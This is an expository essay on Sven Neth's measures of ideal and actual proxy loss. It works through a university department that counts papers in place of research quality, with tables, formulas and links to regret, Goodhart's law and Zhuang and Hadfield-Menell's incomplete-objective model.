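# Ideal and actual proxy loss: how much utility is lost by optimizing a proxy

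## Why people optimize proxies, and how the choice is modelled

A proxy is a simple measure that people try to improve in place of something they care about but find hard to measure. Schools raise test scores to improve education, governments raise GDP to improve welfare, and walkers count steps to improve their health. Proxy loss is the value people give up by optimizing the proxy instead of what they care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth examined when maximizing a proxy does harm and introduced two measures of proxy loss.

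Suppose a university department wants to do good research. It can't measure exactly how good a year's work was, because that depends on the work's significance, its originality and perhaps much else, but it can easily count the papers. The department can leave things alone, publish as many papers as possible, or spend time and money finding out what good research is and then do as much of it as its resources allow.

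It is expensive to find out how good something really is. In the United Kingdom, expert panels grade universities' research in the Research Excellence Framework, and the grades are used to help allocate public funding. The consultancy Technopolis put the cost of the 2021 round at £471 million, according to UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*. Universities spent £430 million of that preparing their submissions. The total was about 3 to 4% of the funding allocated using the results, and the panel scores still only approximate the quality of the research.

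Counting papers is easy, and at first it may well help. But time is limited, and Neth describes how the department starts to make shady tradeoffs. Its members stop caring whether a paper is significant or original and flood the journals with variations of the same one. Something similar may be happening at *Organization Science*. According to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026), submissions there rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 while the quality of the writing fell, and the journal's editors think publish-or-perish incentives make the strain worse. Submissions to one journal are weak evidence about research as a whole, but they show how easily a count can grow.

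Neth starts from a complaint about metrics in the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024). Value capture happens when people whose values are rich or still unsettled find a simplified version of them in their surroundings, often a number, and let it dominate their reasoning without adapting it. Nguyen describes two friends on holiday in Europe who skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily step goals. An academic may still claim to love truth and understanding, yet judge every article by its citation rate. Using a proxy is not in itself value capture. Someone who counts steps for a few months, then checks whether their body feels any better and stops counting if it does not, is still in control of the proxy.

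Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong. It brings clarity and motivation, but it leaves a person or group with values that no longer fit them. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it unclear what. Every proxy leaves out part of what matters, so the charge that proxies distort values applies to all of them. It doesn't settle whether the department should count papers, because it doesn't establish how much the department would lose by doing so, or compared with what. A crude count might still be better than carrying on as before, or than an inquiry that uses up half the research budget.

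### The model

Neth uses a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). They had in mind a person who cannot write down everything they want and so gives a robot an incomplete objective. The mathematics doesn't require a robot, and Neth applies the model to proxies in general.

A state of the world is a list of n numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each feature. A feature is any aspect of the world that affects how good things are, such as the number of papers, their significance, one person's well-being, or the amount of beauty. Each feature i has a lower bound bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.

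True utility, u, scores every state by everything that matters to the decision maker. It can include fairness and justice as well as happiness, and it makes the correct tradeoffs between features. The model does not assume that anyone can write this function down. Proxy utility, û, is the simpler function that the decision maker maximizes instead. It depends on only k of the n features (k < n), and the other n − k are called unmentioned features. For the department, û is the number of papers, and the unmentioned features include significance and originality.

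Resources limit what the department can reach. Let C(s) be a cost function that says how much a state takes to realize, scaled so that a state is affordable when C(s) is zero or less. The feasible set then contains every state that is affordable and respects the lower bounds:

S = {s ∈ ℝⁿ : C(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i}.

The functions u, û and C are continuous, and each strictly increases with every feature it depends on. Other things equal, more of any feature is better but also uses more resources. So once the department has no spare hours, it can produce more papers only by doing less of something else.

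The status quo, s₀, is the state before any optimization. From there the decision maker moves through a sequence of feasible states s₀, s₁, s₂, … towards the proxy optimum, s*, the feasible state with the highest proxy utility. The decision maker can take any route, at any speed. Classical decision theory uses the word "state" differently. For the statistician Leonard Savage, a state is something the decision maker is unsure about and cannot change, whereas here the decision maker changes the state by optimizing.

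The department gets utility u(s₀) if it leaves things alone and u(s*) if it maximizes the count. If it finds out what good research is and maximizes that, it gets the highest value of u in S, minus the measurement cost c of finding out, expressed in units of true utility.

### Three kinds of proxy

The paper count omits some relevant features, and Neth calls this kind of proxy a subset proxy. Subset proxies are the natural ones to study if the problem is that some features are hard to measure, because people then build the proxy from the features they can measure.

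A proxy can also include every relevant feature but weight them too simply. If true utility is αx + βy, where α and β are how much features x and y matter, a decision maker who doesn't know the weights might maximize x + y. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider class called tradeoff proxies. These increase with every relevant feature but may trade them off at the wrong rates, as when someone values 2a + b and the optimizer pursues a + 2b. The paper's example is an automated restaurant manager with reliable data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. Maximizing a tradeoff proxy leads to a state where no feature could rise without another falling. But Cross and colleagues prove that any such state, however little people value it, is the optimum of some tradeoff proxy. For example, one proxy would have the restaurant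 serve as many meals as it can and give up customer satisfaction entirely. The proof gives no estimate of how often people would end up with such a proxy.

The third possibility is to maximize a feature that has no value of its own but tends to accompany one that does. A department might pursue citations only because good papers usually attract them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines such a proxy as one that correlates positively with the true objective across the situations that ordinary behaviour produces. In the paper's traffic simulation, the goal is to cut total commuting time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. Under typical human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time. When an algorithm optimized speed, this correlation broke down and total commuting time was longer than under typical driving.

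Neth's model covers subset proxies directly. With a small change, setting true utility equal to x and proxy utility equal to y, it can also cover correlated proxies, though representing the belief that x and y are correlated would require adding probabilities. The model excludes proxies that include every feature, because it requires k to be smaller than n. The two measures of loss apply to all these proxies, because they require only a true utility function, a feasible set, a status quo and a proxy optimum.

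### What the model leaves out

The basic model has no uncertainty, so the decision maker gets exactly the state they move to. Neth sketches a way to include uncertainty by letting each sᵢ stand for the expected value of feature i, and the mathematical results carry over. But true utility then depends only on those expected values, so the model cannot represent someone who also cares how the features vary together.

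The model also leaves out other agents who respond to the proxy. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for every rat tail. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts that tailless rats were soon running about the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and that some residents farmed rats for their tails. A head of department who pays a bonus per paper faces the same sort of problem, but the model treats the department as a single optimizer with full control over its own state.

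The model also leaves out outside events. A flood in the laboratory could lower true utility even while optimizing the proxy was helping, and anyone watching only the total would blame the proxy. Outside events might also stop optimization early and prevent some of the damage, but Neth thinks it unwise to rely on that.

The model also holds u fixed, whereas the value capture that Nguyen complains about changes what people want. Someone completely captured by the step count might look back on the missed operas and report no loss. Any loss the model assigns to them is measured by the values they held before.

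### Proxy failure and the two baselines

John and colleagues coined the term "proxy failure" for a partial or complete divergence between a proxy and the goal behind it. Neth uses it more narrowly, for cases where optimizing the proxy eventually lowers true utility. A related idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording goes back to *‘Improving ratings’*, an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart's own 1975 remark was about statistical regularities that collapse when people use them for control.

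*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for noise. At extreme values of the measure, its usual relation to the goal may no longer hold. Intervening on the measure can break its causal link with the goal. Other agents can exploit the measure. Neth's model has no noise and no other agents, so proxy failure has a simpler cause there. Optimizing the proxy moves resources from what it omits to what it includes.

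A small example from Neth shows this. Its two features are happiness and beauty, but they can just as well be papers, x, and significance, y. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. Both features have a lower bound of zero, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The units are arbitrary. The department starts at x = 3 and y = 3, puts its spare resources into papers, and then gives up significance for still more papers.

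| Step | Papers (x) | Significance (y) | Resources used (limit 20) | True utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| Some significance given up | 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| More given up | 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| Proxy optimum | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

The paper count rises at every step. True utility also rises while there are spare resources, then falls below where it began. Significance is at its lower bound at the proxy optimum, because any resources still spent on it could have produced more papers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a larger example, a content recommendation system. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Optimizing only revenue and engagement first raised true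 utility and then lowered it, and optimizing any other pair also ended in a loss.

Whether the department should regret maximizing the count depends on what the result is compared with. If it started at x = 3 and y = 3, its true utility fell from 6 to 4.25. If it started at x = 2 and y = 2, its true utility rose slightly, from 4 to 4.25. In either case, it could have reached about 6.64 by bringing both papers and significance to 3.32. Neth defines ideal proxy loss, ℓ₁, as the shortfall from the best feasible state, and actual proxy loss, ℓ₂, as the shortfall from the status quo. The department needs the first to judge whether an inquiry into good research is worth the resources it would take, and the second to judge whether maximizing the count is better than leaving things alone.

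## Defining the two losses and comparing the three options

In symbols, Neth's two losses are:

- Ideal proxy loss: ℓ₁ = max u(s) − u(s*), where the maximum runs over every state s in S.
- Actual proxy loss: ℓ₂ = u(s₀) − u(s*).

In the example, a state with papers x and significance y costs 2ˣ + 2ʸ, and the department has 20 units to spend. It does the best research by spending all 20 and splitting them equally between the two features. Each extra unit of a feature doubles that feature's cost, so if one feature were higher, the department could give up a little of it and use the savings to gain more of the lower one than it gave up. An equal split means 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, so both features are log₂ 10, about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64.

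To maximize the count, the department lets significance fall to zero. That still uses 2⁰ = 1 unit, which leaves 19 for papers. So x is log₂ 19, about 4.25, and true utility is also about 4.25. The gap between the two results is 2.396 before rounding, so ideal loss is 2.40.

Actual loss depends on where the department started, but ideal loss does not. If the department started at x = 3 and y = 3, written (3, 3), actual loss is 1.75. If it started at (2, 2), actual loss is −0.25, which is a small gain.

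Ideal loss is never negative, because the proxy optimum is a feasible state and its true utility can't exceed the highest true utility in the feasible set. That highest value exists because u is continuous and S is closed and bounded. Ideal loss is zero only when the proxy optimum also maximizes true utility over the feasible set.

Nor can actual loss exceed ideal loss. The status quo is feasible too, so u(s₀) is at most max u(s), and subtracting u(s*) from both sides gives ℓ₂ ≤ ℓ₁. The difference between them is

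ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ = max u(s) − u(s₀),

because u(s*) cancels. This is the attainable gain, the most that the department could improve on its starting point if it knew exactly what good research was and learned it for free. It is 0.64 from (3, 3) and 2.64 from (2, 2). The proxy plays no part in it.

This comparison assumes that the department can keep the status quo. Suppose its funding is cut so that it can afford only 10 units instead of 20. The old state (3, 3) costs 16, so the department can no longer afford it. The highest utility it can now reach is 4.64, and maximizing the count gives 3.17, so ideal loss is 1.47. Measuring the loss from the old state instead gives 2.83, which is larger because it includes the 1.36 that the department would lose to the cut even if it did the best research it could still afford. The right baseline here is the state that doing nothing would now lead to.

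The baseline also changes over time. Once the department has spent years at the proxy optimum, that optimum is its status quo, so continuing with the count has an actual loss of zero. Someone deciding whether to abandon an entrenched metric will therefore find no actual loss in keeping it. The ideal loss is still 2.40, which now equals the attainable gain.

### Both losses as forms of regret

Ideal proxy loss is what decision theorists call regret. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) defines the regret of an action as the highest welfare that any available action would yield, given how the world really is, minus the welfare that the chosen action yields. Here the available actions are the feasible states, the unknown fact about the world is which function is true utility, and ideal proxy loss is the regret of choosing s*. Planners usually don't know the facts, so some of them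 look for the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. With u fixed, the regret of s* is a single number. Regret in this sense doesn't require anyone to feel it or know about it, so a department that never stops believing in the paper count has still lost 2.40.

Manski calls it as-if optimization when a planner estimates a model and then does whatever would be best if the estimate were accurate. He argues that the planner should judge this procedure by how it performs in every situation the planner thinks possible, including those the model leaves out. Maximizing a proxy has the same structure, since the department does whatever would be best if papers were all that mattered. The state it chooses has as many papers as any feasible state, so the loss appears only when that state is judged by true utility.

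One American guideline recommended that doctors consider preventive drugs for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. A doctor who follows it treats the prediction as if it were accurate. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) study such decisions using regret, which is the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the welfare lost when that happens. They measure regret against the ideal decision of someone who knows the true risk, not against the best decision that an institution would permit.

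The department has to make the same choice when it defines its feasible set. If the university requires it to publish a minimum number of papers, the best state that follows the rule may be worse than the best state overall. In that case, ideal loss is smaller when measured against the best state the rule allows, and the rest of the shortfall is due to the rule. A department that can't change the rule should restrict the feasible set to states that follow it, but a university reconsidering the rule should not.

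Operations researchers use a loss of the same form. Suppose a company predicts the travel time on each road and sends its vans along the route with the shortest predicted time. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure the quality of the predictions by the true cost of the chosen route minus the true cost of the best one. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) calls this measure "decision regret". The order of subtraction is reversed only because the company minimizes a cost, whereas the department maximizes a utility.

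Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate their measure with two roads between the same two points and 20 observations of each road's cost. The usual method, least squares, fits a straight line to each road's costs. These lines follow the data closely, but over a range of conditions they lead to the wrong choice of road. When Elmachtoub and Grigas instead chose lines to minimize the loss from bad decisions, the lines looked nothing like the data but led to the right choice in all 20 cases.

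A proxy can be badly wrong about how good each state is and cause no ideal loss, as long as it gives the best state the highest score. A proxy that is nearly right about most states can still cause ideal loss if it is wrong about the one it ranks first. The proxy's units don't affect the loss, because the department ends up in the same state whether it counts papers singly or in dozens.

Actual proxy loss is also a regret, but against a fixed alternative. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call a policy safe if it is guaranteed to do at least as well as a given baseline strategy. They assume that the decision maker has an inaccurate model of how the world responds to actions, but knows how inaccurate it is. Their method departs from the baseline only where the model is accurate. By their definition, maximizing the paper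 count is safe if the department can be sure that ℓ₂ is zero or less. This condition holds from (2, 2) but not from (3, 3). Even from (2, 2), maximizing the count still gives up 2.40 in utility.

### When to keep the status quo, use the proxy or pay

Keeping the status quo yields u(s₀), maximizing the proxy (the count) yields u(s*), and paying for an inquiry into good research yields max u(s) − c, where c is the measurement cost. Neth compares the last two options. Paying is at least as good as maximizing the proxy when max u(s) − c ≥ u(s*), or c ≤ ℓ₁, and the two tie when the measurement cost equals the ideal loss. Neth does not spell out the full rule, but the definitions also settle the other two comparisons. Maximizing the proxy beats the status quo when ℓ₂ is negative, and paying is at least as good as the status quo when max u(s) − c ≥ u(s₀), or c ≤ ℓ₁ − ℓ₂.

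Paying has to pass both tests to be the best option, so the measurement cost must be no more than the smaller of ℓ₁ and ℓ₁ − ℓ₂. When actual loss, ℓ₂, is positive, the status quo is better than the proxy, and the limit is the attainable gain, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂. If the cost is above that limit, the department should keep the status quo. When ℓ₂ is negative, the proxy is better than the status quo, and the limit is ideal loss, ℓ₁. If the cost is above that, the department should use the proxy.

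The condition c ≤ ℓ₁ only determines whether the inquiry is at least as good as optimizing the count, and both can be worse than staying put. Suppose the department is at (3, 3), where its utility is 6, and an inquiry into good research would cost 1. Since 1 is less than 2.40, the condition favours the inquiry, which would leave the department with 6.64 − 1 = 5.64. That is more than the 4.25 it would get from optimizing the count, but less than the 6 it already has.

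The table applies the full rule, as derived from Neth's definitions, to both starting points and three measurement costs.

| Start | Cost c | Leave things alone | Maximize the count | Pay | Is c ≤ ℓ₁? | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0.5 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.14 | Yes | Pay |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 6 | 4.25 | 5.64 | Yes | Leave things alone |
| (3, 3) | 2.5 | 6 | 4.25 | 4.14 | No | Leave things alone |
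| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.14 | Yes | Pay |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 4 | 4.25 | 5.64 | Yes | Pay |
| (2, 2) | 2.5 | 4 | 4.25 | 4.14 | No | Maximize the count |

From (3, 3), following Neth's condition leads to the wrong choice for every cost between 0.64 and 2.40. From (2, 2) it never does, because there the count is better than doing nothing and is the only serious alternative to paying. The last row shows why comparing the inquiry with the status quo isn't enough either. An inquiry that costs 2.5 would improve on doing nothing by 0.14, but the count would improve on doing nothing by 0.25.

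None of this makes Neth's condition wrong, since it answers the question of someone who will maximize the proxy unless they pay for something better. A dean who has already promised the university more papers may be in that position. The department at (3, 3) is not, unless something prevents it from carrying on as before. (It could also raise the count only until its spare resources ran out, which would bring it to 6.58, if it knew when to stop.)

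The measurement cost has to be in units of true utility, but the resources an inquiry uses are usually measured in hours or pounds. The conversion is easy in the example. Suppose the inquiry uses up r of the department's 20 units. The department then splits the remaining 20 − r equally and gets 2 log₂((20 − r)/2) instead of 6.64. An inquiry that takes half the budget leaves 10 units and a true utility of 4.64, so the measurement cost is exactly 2. Even that inquiry is worthwhile from (2, 2), because 4.64 is more than the 4.25 from the count, but it would be a serious mistake from (3, 3).

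The state (3, 3) uses 16 units and leaves 4 spare. If the department spends those 4 on finding out what good research is, it learns that the best it can do with the other 16 is to stay at (3, 3). It therefore forgoes 0.64, the whole gain attainable from (3, 3).

The model has one final state and one measurement cost, but a department might also pay for an inquiry once and benefit for years. If its true utility is a yearly amount, it should compare the one-off cost with the total loss or gain over the years in which it would use the answer. At (3, 3), an inquiry that costs 1 isn't worth it for a single year. It is slightly better than leaving things alone over two years, yielding 2 × 6.64 − 1 ≈ 12.29 rather than 12. This assumes that what counts as good research stays the same and that the department cares about both years equally.

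### What the comparisons require of utility

Some of the comparisons don't require exact true utilities such as 6.64, which may seem an odd number to assign to a department's research. The sign of ℓ₂, for example, depends only on whether the research is better now than it would be at the proxy optimum. Any function that ranks those two states correctly gives the right sign.

This is what decision theorists call an ordinal comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an ordinal utility function represents only how someone ranks the options, so any other function that produces the same ranking represents their preferences equally well. The entry also questions whether people can rank everything, and doubts, for instance, that anyone must be able to compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty.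 Finding the sign of actual loss doesn't require a complete ranking, because it involves comparing only two states.

Comparing c with ℓ₁ requires more than a ranking of states. Replacing the department's true utility, x + y, with 2^(x + y) leaves the ranking unchanged, but the best state now scores 100, the status quo (3, 3) scores 64 and the proxy optimum scores 19. The fall from the status quo to the proxy optimum was 2.7 times as large as the attainable gain on the old scale, and is 1.25 times as large on the new one (45 against 36). If the department keeps c at 1, it will now choose the inquiry, since 99 is more than 64, so an arbitrary choice of numbers has changed its decision even though the facts about research are the same.

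Avoiding this requires differences in utility to be meaningful, so that one improvement can be twice as large as another. Utility functions of this kind are called cardinal or interval-valued, and each is unique up to a positive linear transformation, au + b with a greater than zero (Neth calls this a positive affine transformation). Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but the larger of two warmings is the same on both scales.

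When the department multiplies its utilities by a and adds b, both losses are multiplied by a and b cancels. Neth therefore assumes that true utility and cost are unique up to such transformations. But the measurement cost is a difference in utility, so it has to be multiplied by the same a, and adding a constant to it would make the comparison meaningless.

A cardinal scale is usually constructed from preferences over lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are indifferent between getting Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If they value lotteries by their expected utility, Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

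The department can rate its status quo in the same way. Let p be the chance of the best feasible research, with the proxy optimum as the other prize, that would make a lottery exactly as good as staying at (3, 3). Then

u(s₀) = p · max u(s) + (1 − p) · u(s*),

and solving for p gives ℓ₂/ℓ₁, or 0.73. The department can also put a price on the inquiry by asking what risk of ending up at the proxy optimum, instead of the best state, would be as bad as bearing the cost. A cost of 1 corresponds to a risk of 42%. Paying is better than the status quo only if that risk is below 1 − p, which is 27%, so the department should decline.

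These questions have exact answers in the example but would be very hard to answer in practice. To compare a lottery over the best feasible research with anything else, the department needs some idea of what that research is, and it was going to pay for an inquiry to find that out. The lotteries show that the comparison between c and ℓ₁ is meaningful, but they don't make it easy to carry out.

A department that distrusts scales can sometimes manage with rankings alone. If the inquiry uses only the department's own hours, the department ends up with less time for research but a better idea of how to spend it. It can rank that state directly against the status quo and the proxy optimum, without a separate figure for c. It needs a scale when the inquiry has other drawbacks, such as using money that would have gone to teaching or causing ill feeling among colleagues whose work is being judged.

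### Loss as a share of what was at stake

Even on a cardinal scale, 2.40 by itself is not informative, because the unit is arbitrary. Nor can two departments compare their losses by comparing the numbers, since each may use its own unit. One remedy is to divide the loss by the distance between the best and worst results available. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, does this for policies, which are rules that tell an agent how to act in each situation. His proportional regret is

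(best value − value of the policy followed) / (best value − worst value),

where the best and worst values are those that any policy could achieve from the same starting state. He sets it to zero when the best and worst values are equal, because no choice could then make a difference. It always lies between 0 and 1.

Turner proposed proportional regret because he was dissatisfied with two other measures. Plain regret grows tenfold when every reward is multiplied by ten, although the same policies remain best. Relative regret divides the loss by the best value, so it is unaffected by multiplying every reward but still changes when a constant is added. The department's relative regret is 2.40/6.64, or 36%. If it adds 10 to the utility of every state, the best state scores 16.64 and relative regret drops to 14%, though its research hasn't changed. Proportional regret is 36% in both cases because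 the added 10 cancels in both the numerator and the denominator.

In the model, proportional regret is ideal loss divided by max u(s) − min u(s). The worst feasible state is (0, 0), with no papers and no significance, so the range is 6.64. The status quo falls short of the best feasible state by 10% of this range at (3, 3) and by 40% at (2, 2). Starting from (2, 2), maximizing the count therefore reduces the shortfall from 40% to 36%.

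The share's weak point is that it depends on the worst state, which nobody intends to choose. Suppose retracted papers counted as negative papers, so that x could fall as low as −10. The proxy optimum, the best state and the ideal loss of 2.40 would stay the same, but the range would grow to 16.64 and the share would fall from 36% to 14%. The department would look much more successful because a worse state had become possible.

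Turner also shows that a policy with a proportional regret of p under one reward function has a proportional regret of 1 − p under the opposite function, which rewards whatever the first penalizes. An agent that can't rule out either function, and can't learn which is correct, therefore risks a proportional regret of at least one half whatever it does. Neth's model excludes this case because it assumes that more of any feature is always better, so no two admissible true utilities are exact opposites.

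For a decision about the status quo, the attainable gain, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, is a more useful denominator. Dividing −ℓ₂ by it gives the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivers. Like proportional regret, this share doesn't depend on the unit or zero point, and it doesn't involve the worst state. From (2, 2), the count delivers 9% of what the department could have gained. From (3, 3), it delivers −272%, because the department loses 2.7 times as much as it could have gained. The share is undefined when the status quo is already the best feasible state and becomes very large and unstable when the status quo is nearly the best, so it is best reported with the losses.

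A share of the range cannot replace c in the three-way rule. Giving up 36% of the range may be tolerable if the whole range is trivial, and giving up 1% may be a disaster if lives are at stake. To use shares in the rule, the department would have to express the measurement cost as a share of the same range.

### When several states maximize the proxy

The discussion so far assumes that the proxy has only one optimum. Neth makes this assumption for simplicity and mentions two ways to drop it. One is to take the maximizer with the lowest true utility, and the other is to assign probabilities to the routes that optimization might take.

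Suppose the department writes both research articles and review articles. Both kinds count equally towards the number of papers and take the same effort to write, but a review article is worth half as much as a research article. The department now starts with 2 research articles, no reviews and a significance of 2, which gives a true utility of 4 as before. The best feasible state has no reviews, and its true utility is still 6.64.

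Any mix of research articles and reviews that adds up to 4.25, with significance at zero, maximizes the count. If they are all research articles, true utility is 4.25, ideal loss is 2.40 and actual loss is −0.25. If they are all reviews, true utility is 2.12, ideal loss is 4.52 and actual loss is 1.88. Whether maximizing the count is better or worse than doing nothing therefore depends on which of the tied mixes is chosen.

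A worst-case analysis uses the second set of figures. Elmachtoub and Grigas also assume the worst when options tie. They explain that if a company could always choose the truly cheapest of the tied routes, it could predict a cost of zero for every road. All routes would then tie, the company would take the cheapest, and its worthless prediction would have a loss of zero. Under the same assumption, a metric that gave every department full marks would appear to do no harm.

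They also note that ties matter only in degenerate cases. The example is such a case, since it depends on research articles and reviews taking exactly the same effort. If reviews were very slightly quicker to write, the only proxy optimum would consist entirely of reviews, because both kinds count equally and the effort saved could go into writing more papers. A small change therefore breaks the tie in favour of whichever kind takes less effort, and work that takes less effort is often less valuable. This makes the worst case less pessimistic than it sounds.

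Probabilities are better when the department knows something about how it would reach the optimum. For example, if its members much prefer research articles, they may keep writing them as the count rises. With an even chance of all research articles or all reviews, expected ideal loss is 3.46 and expected actual loss is 0.81, so the department should not maximize the count. It would have to be at least 88% sure of ending up with research articles for maximizing the count to be as good as the status quo.

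That calculation averages utilities, so it needs a cardinal scale even to find the sign of actual loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why a ranking isn't enough. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 has an average of 3, which is better than the 2.5 from an even chance of 0 and 5. If the numbers express only a ranking, we can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing the order, and the second gamble becomes the better one. The worst-case method doesn't have this problem because it only compares the worst of the tied states with the status quo.

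Of the three comparisons, only the one between paying for the inquiry and keeping the status quo doesn't depend on how a tie is broken, because the attainable gain doesn't involve the proxy optimum. Paying is at least as good as the status quo whenever the inquiry costs no more than 2.64.

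## Predicting whether each loss is positive

The figures in the department's example come from a true utility function, which a real department would not have. It may still be able to tell whether a loss is positive if it knows what the proxy omits and roughly how much the omitted features matter. Neth argues that maximizing a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, and that the resulting state is usually worse than the best feasible one and often worse than the status quo.

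### What happens to the features a proxy omits

The first step is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that if optimization settles on a state, every feature the proxy doesn't mention is at its lower bound in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the department has reached a state s* with the highest possible paper count, but significance is still above its lower bound. Let it lower significance by a small amount ε. The count stays the same, because it doesn't depend on significance, but the department now has resources to spare. If ε is small enough, significance is still above its bound, and the department can use the spare resources to raise the number of papers by some small amount δ. The new state,

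s′ = s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ,

is feasible and has a higher count than s*. (Here k is the unmentioned feature, j is a mentioned one, and eₖ and eⱼ stand for one unit of each.) So s* did not have the highest possible count after all. The argument works for any unmentioned feature and any proxy optimum, including tied ones.

The proof assumes that the proxy ignores feature k and strictly increases with feature j. It also assumes that cost is continuous and strictly increases with k, so that lowering k always frees some resources for j. These assumptions can fail, for example if journals reject papers with no significance. Past a certain point, cutting significance then makes each paper harder to publish and no longer frees resources, so even a department that cares only about the number of papers will keep some significance. A feature the proxy ignores is also safe if it costs nothing. If colleagues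 can be polite to each other without losing any research time, maximizing the number of papers gives them no reason to stop being polite.

The proof requires no assumptions about true utility, so the theorem also applies to proxies that are correlated with it, such as citations. If quality uses resources that could have gone into getting cited, maximizing citations reduces quality to its lower bound. Neth suggests that this explains why the correlation between a proxy and a goal tends to disappear when the proxy is optimized.

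The theorem describes only where optimization ends, not how long the department takes to get there or what happens on the way. True utility may rise for years first. Neth acknowledges that one could reply with Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it foolish to hope that we will be dead before the proxy fails.

### When the proxy falls short of the best feasible state

Having every unmentioned feature at its lower bound sounds bad, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may not even be suboptimal. Neth gives a case in which the ideal loss is zero. There are two features, x and y, with lower bounds of zero. A state is feasible if

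2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Let y be the number of papers and x the polish of their prose. Polish costs eight times as much as papers at the same level, and is worth half as much.

Maximizing y sets x to zero and leaves 12 units for papers, so y is log₂ 12, about 3.58, and true utility is about 7.17. This is the highest true utility of any feasible state, so the department was right to neglect polish when it maximized the count. Moving a little of the budget into polish would gain about 0.18 of true utility per unit of resources and lose about 0.24 from papers.

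Neth's condition for ruling out such cases is Minimal Balance:

*In every feasible state that maximizes true utility, some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.*

If this holds, ideal proxy loss is positive. At the proxy optimum, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound, so that state does not maximize true utility.

When the proxy is a single feature, the converse is also true: ideal loss is positive only if Minimal Balance holds. If some best state has every unmentioned feature at its lower bound, the rest of the budget goes to the one mentioned feature. Maximizing the proxy produces the same state, so ideal loss is zero. With two or more mentioned features, ideal loss can be positive even when Minimal Balance fails, because the proxy may also get the tradeoffs between those features wrong.

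To check Minimal Balance directly, the department would have to know what the best state looks like. It can often get by with a comparison at the proxy optimum, using what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the sensitivity of a feature. This is the true utility gained by raising the feature slightly, divided by the cost of doing so:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂u/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

Ideal loss must be positive if an unmentioned feature has a higher sensitivity at the proxy optimum than a mentioned feature that is above its lower bound, because moving some resources to the unmentioned feature would raise true utility. Polish fails this test because its sensitivity is 0.18, against 0.24 for the mentioned feature. Significance in the original example passes easily because, with 19 of the 20 units spent on papers, additional resources add true utility 19 times as fast when spent on significance as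 when spent on papers. A department that doesn't know its true utility in general may still be sure that writing a hundredth variation on a paper would add less true utility than spending an afternoon making one of the papers more significant.

Neth argues for Minimal Balance by noting that people use proxies because some features are hard to measure, and it would be surprising if none of those features deserved any resources. The condition permits tradeoffs. For example, the department may well do better research by making each paper slightly less significant and writing many more. The condition requires only that the best state never sacrifices all the unmentioned features completely. Neth compares this to the ideal of a well-rounded world.

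Neth also compares the features to people negotiating over a fixed stock of resources. Maximizing true utility gives the best agreement for all of them, while maximizing the proxy gives the best agreement for the few who are in the room. Minimal Balance then means that the best agreement for everyone leaves at least one absent person with something. Neth thinks this fits the bargaining theory that the mathematician John Nash introduced in 1950.

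The analogy supports Minimal Balance only if true utility already resembles a fair bargain between features. Nash's solution maximizes the product of what the parties gain compared with having no agreement. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, so everyone gains something whenever that is possible. That is reasonable for people, who can refuse a deal that gives them nothing and have a claim to fair treatment, but polish has no such claim. If the department divided its resources between polish and papers by Nash's rule, with zero of each as the alternative to agreement, it would get about 0.88 of polish and 2.41 of papers. Its true utility would be 5.70, well below the 7.17 it gets by ignoring polish.

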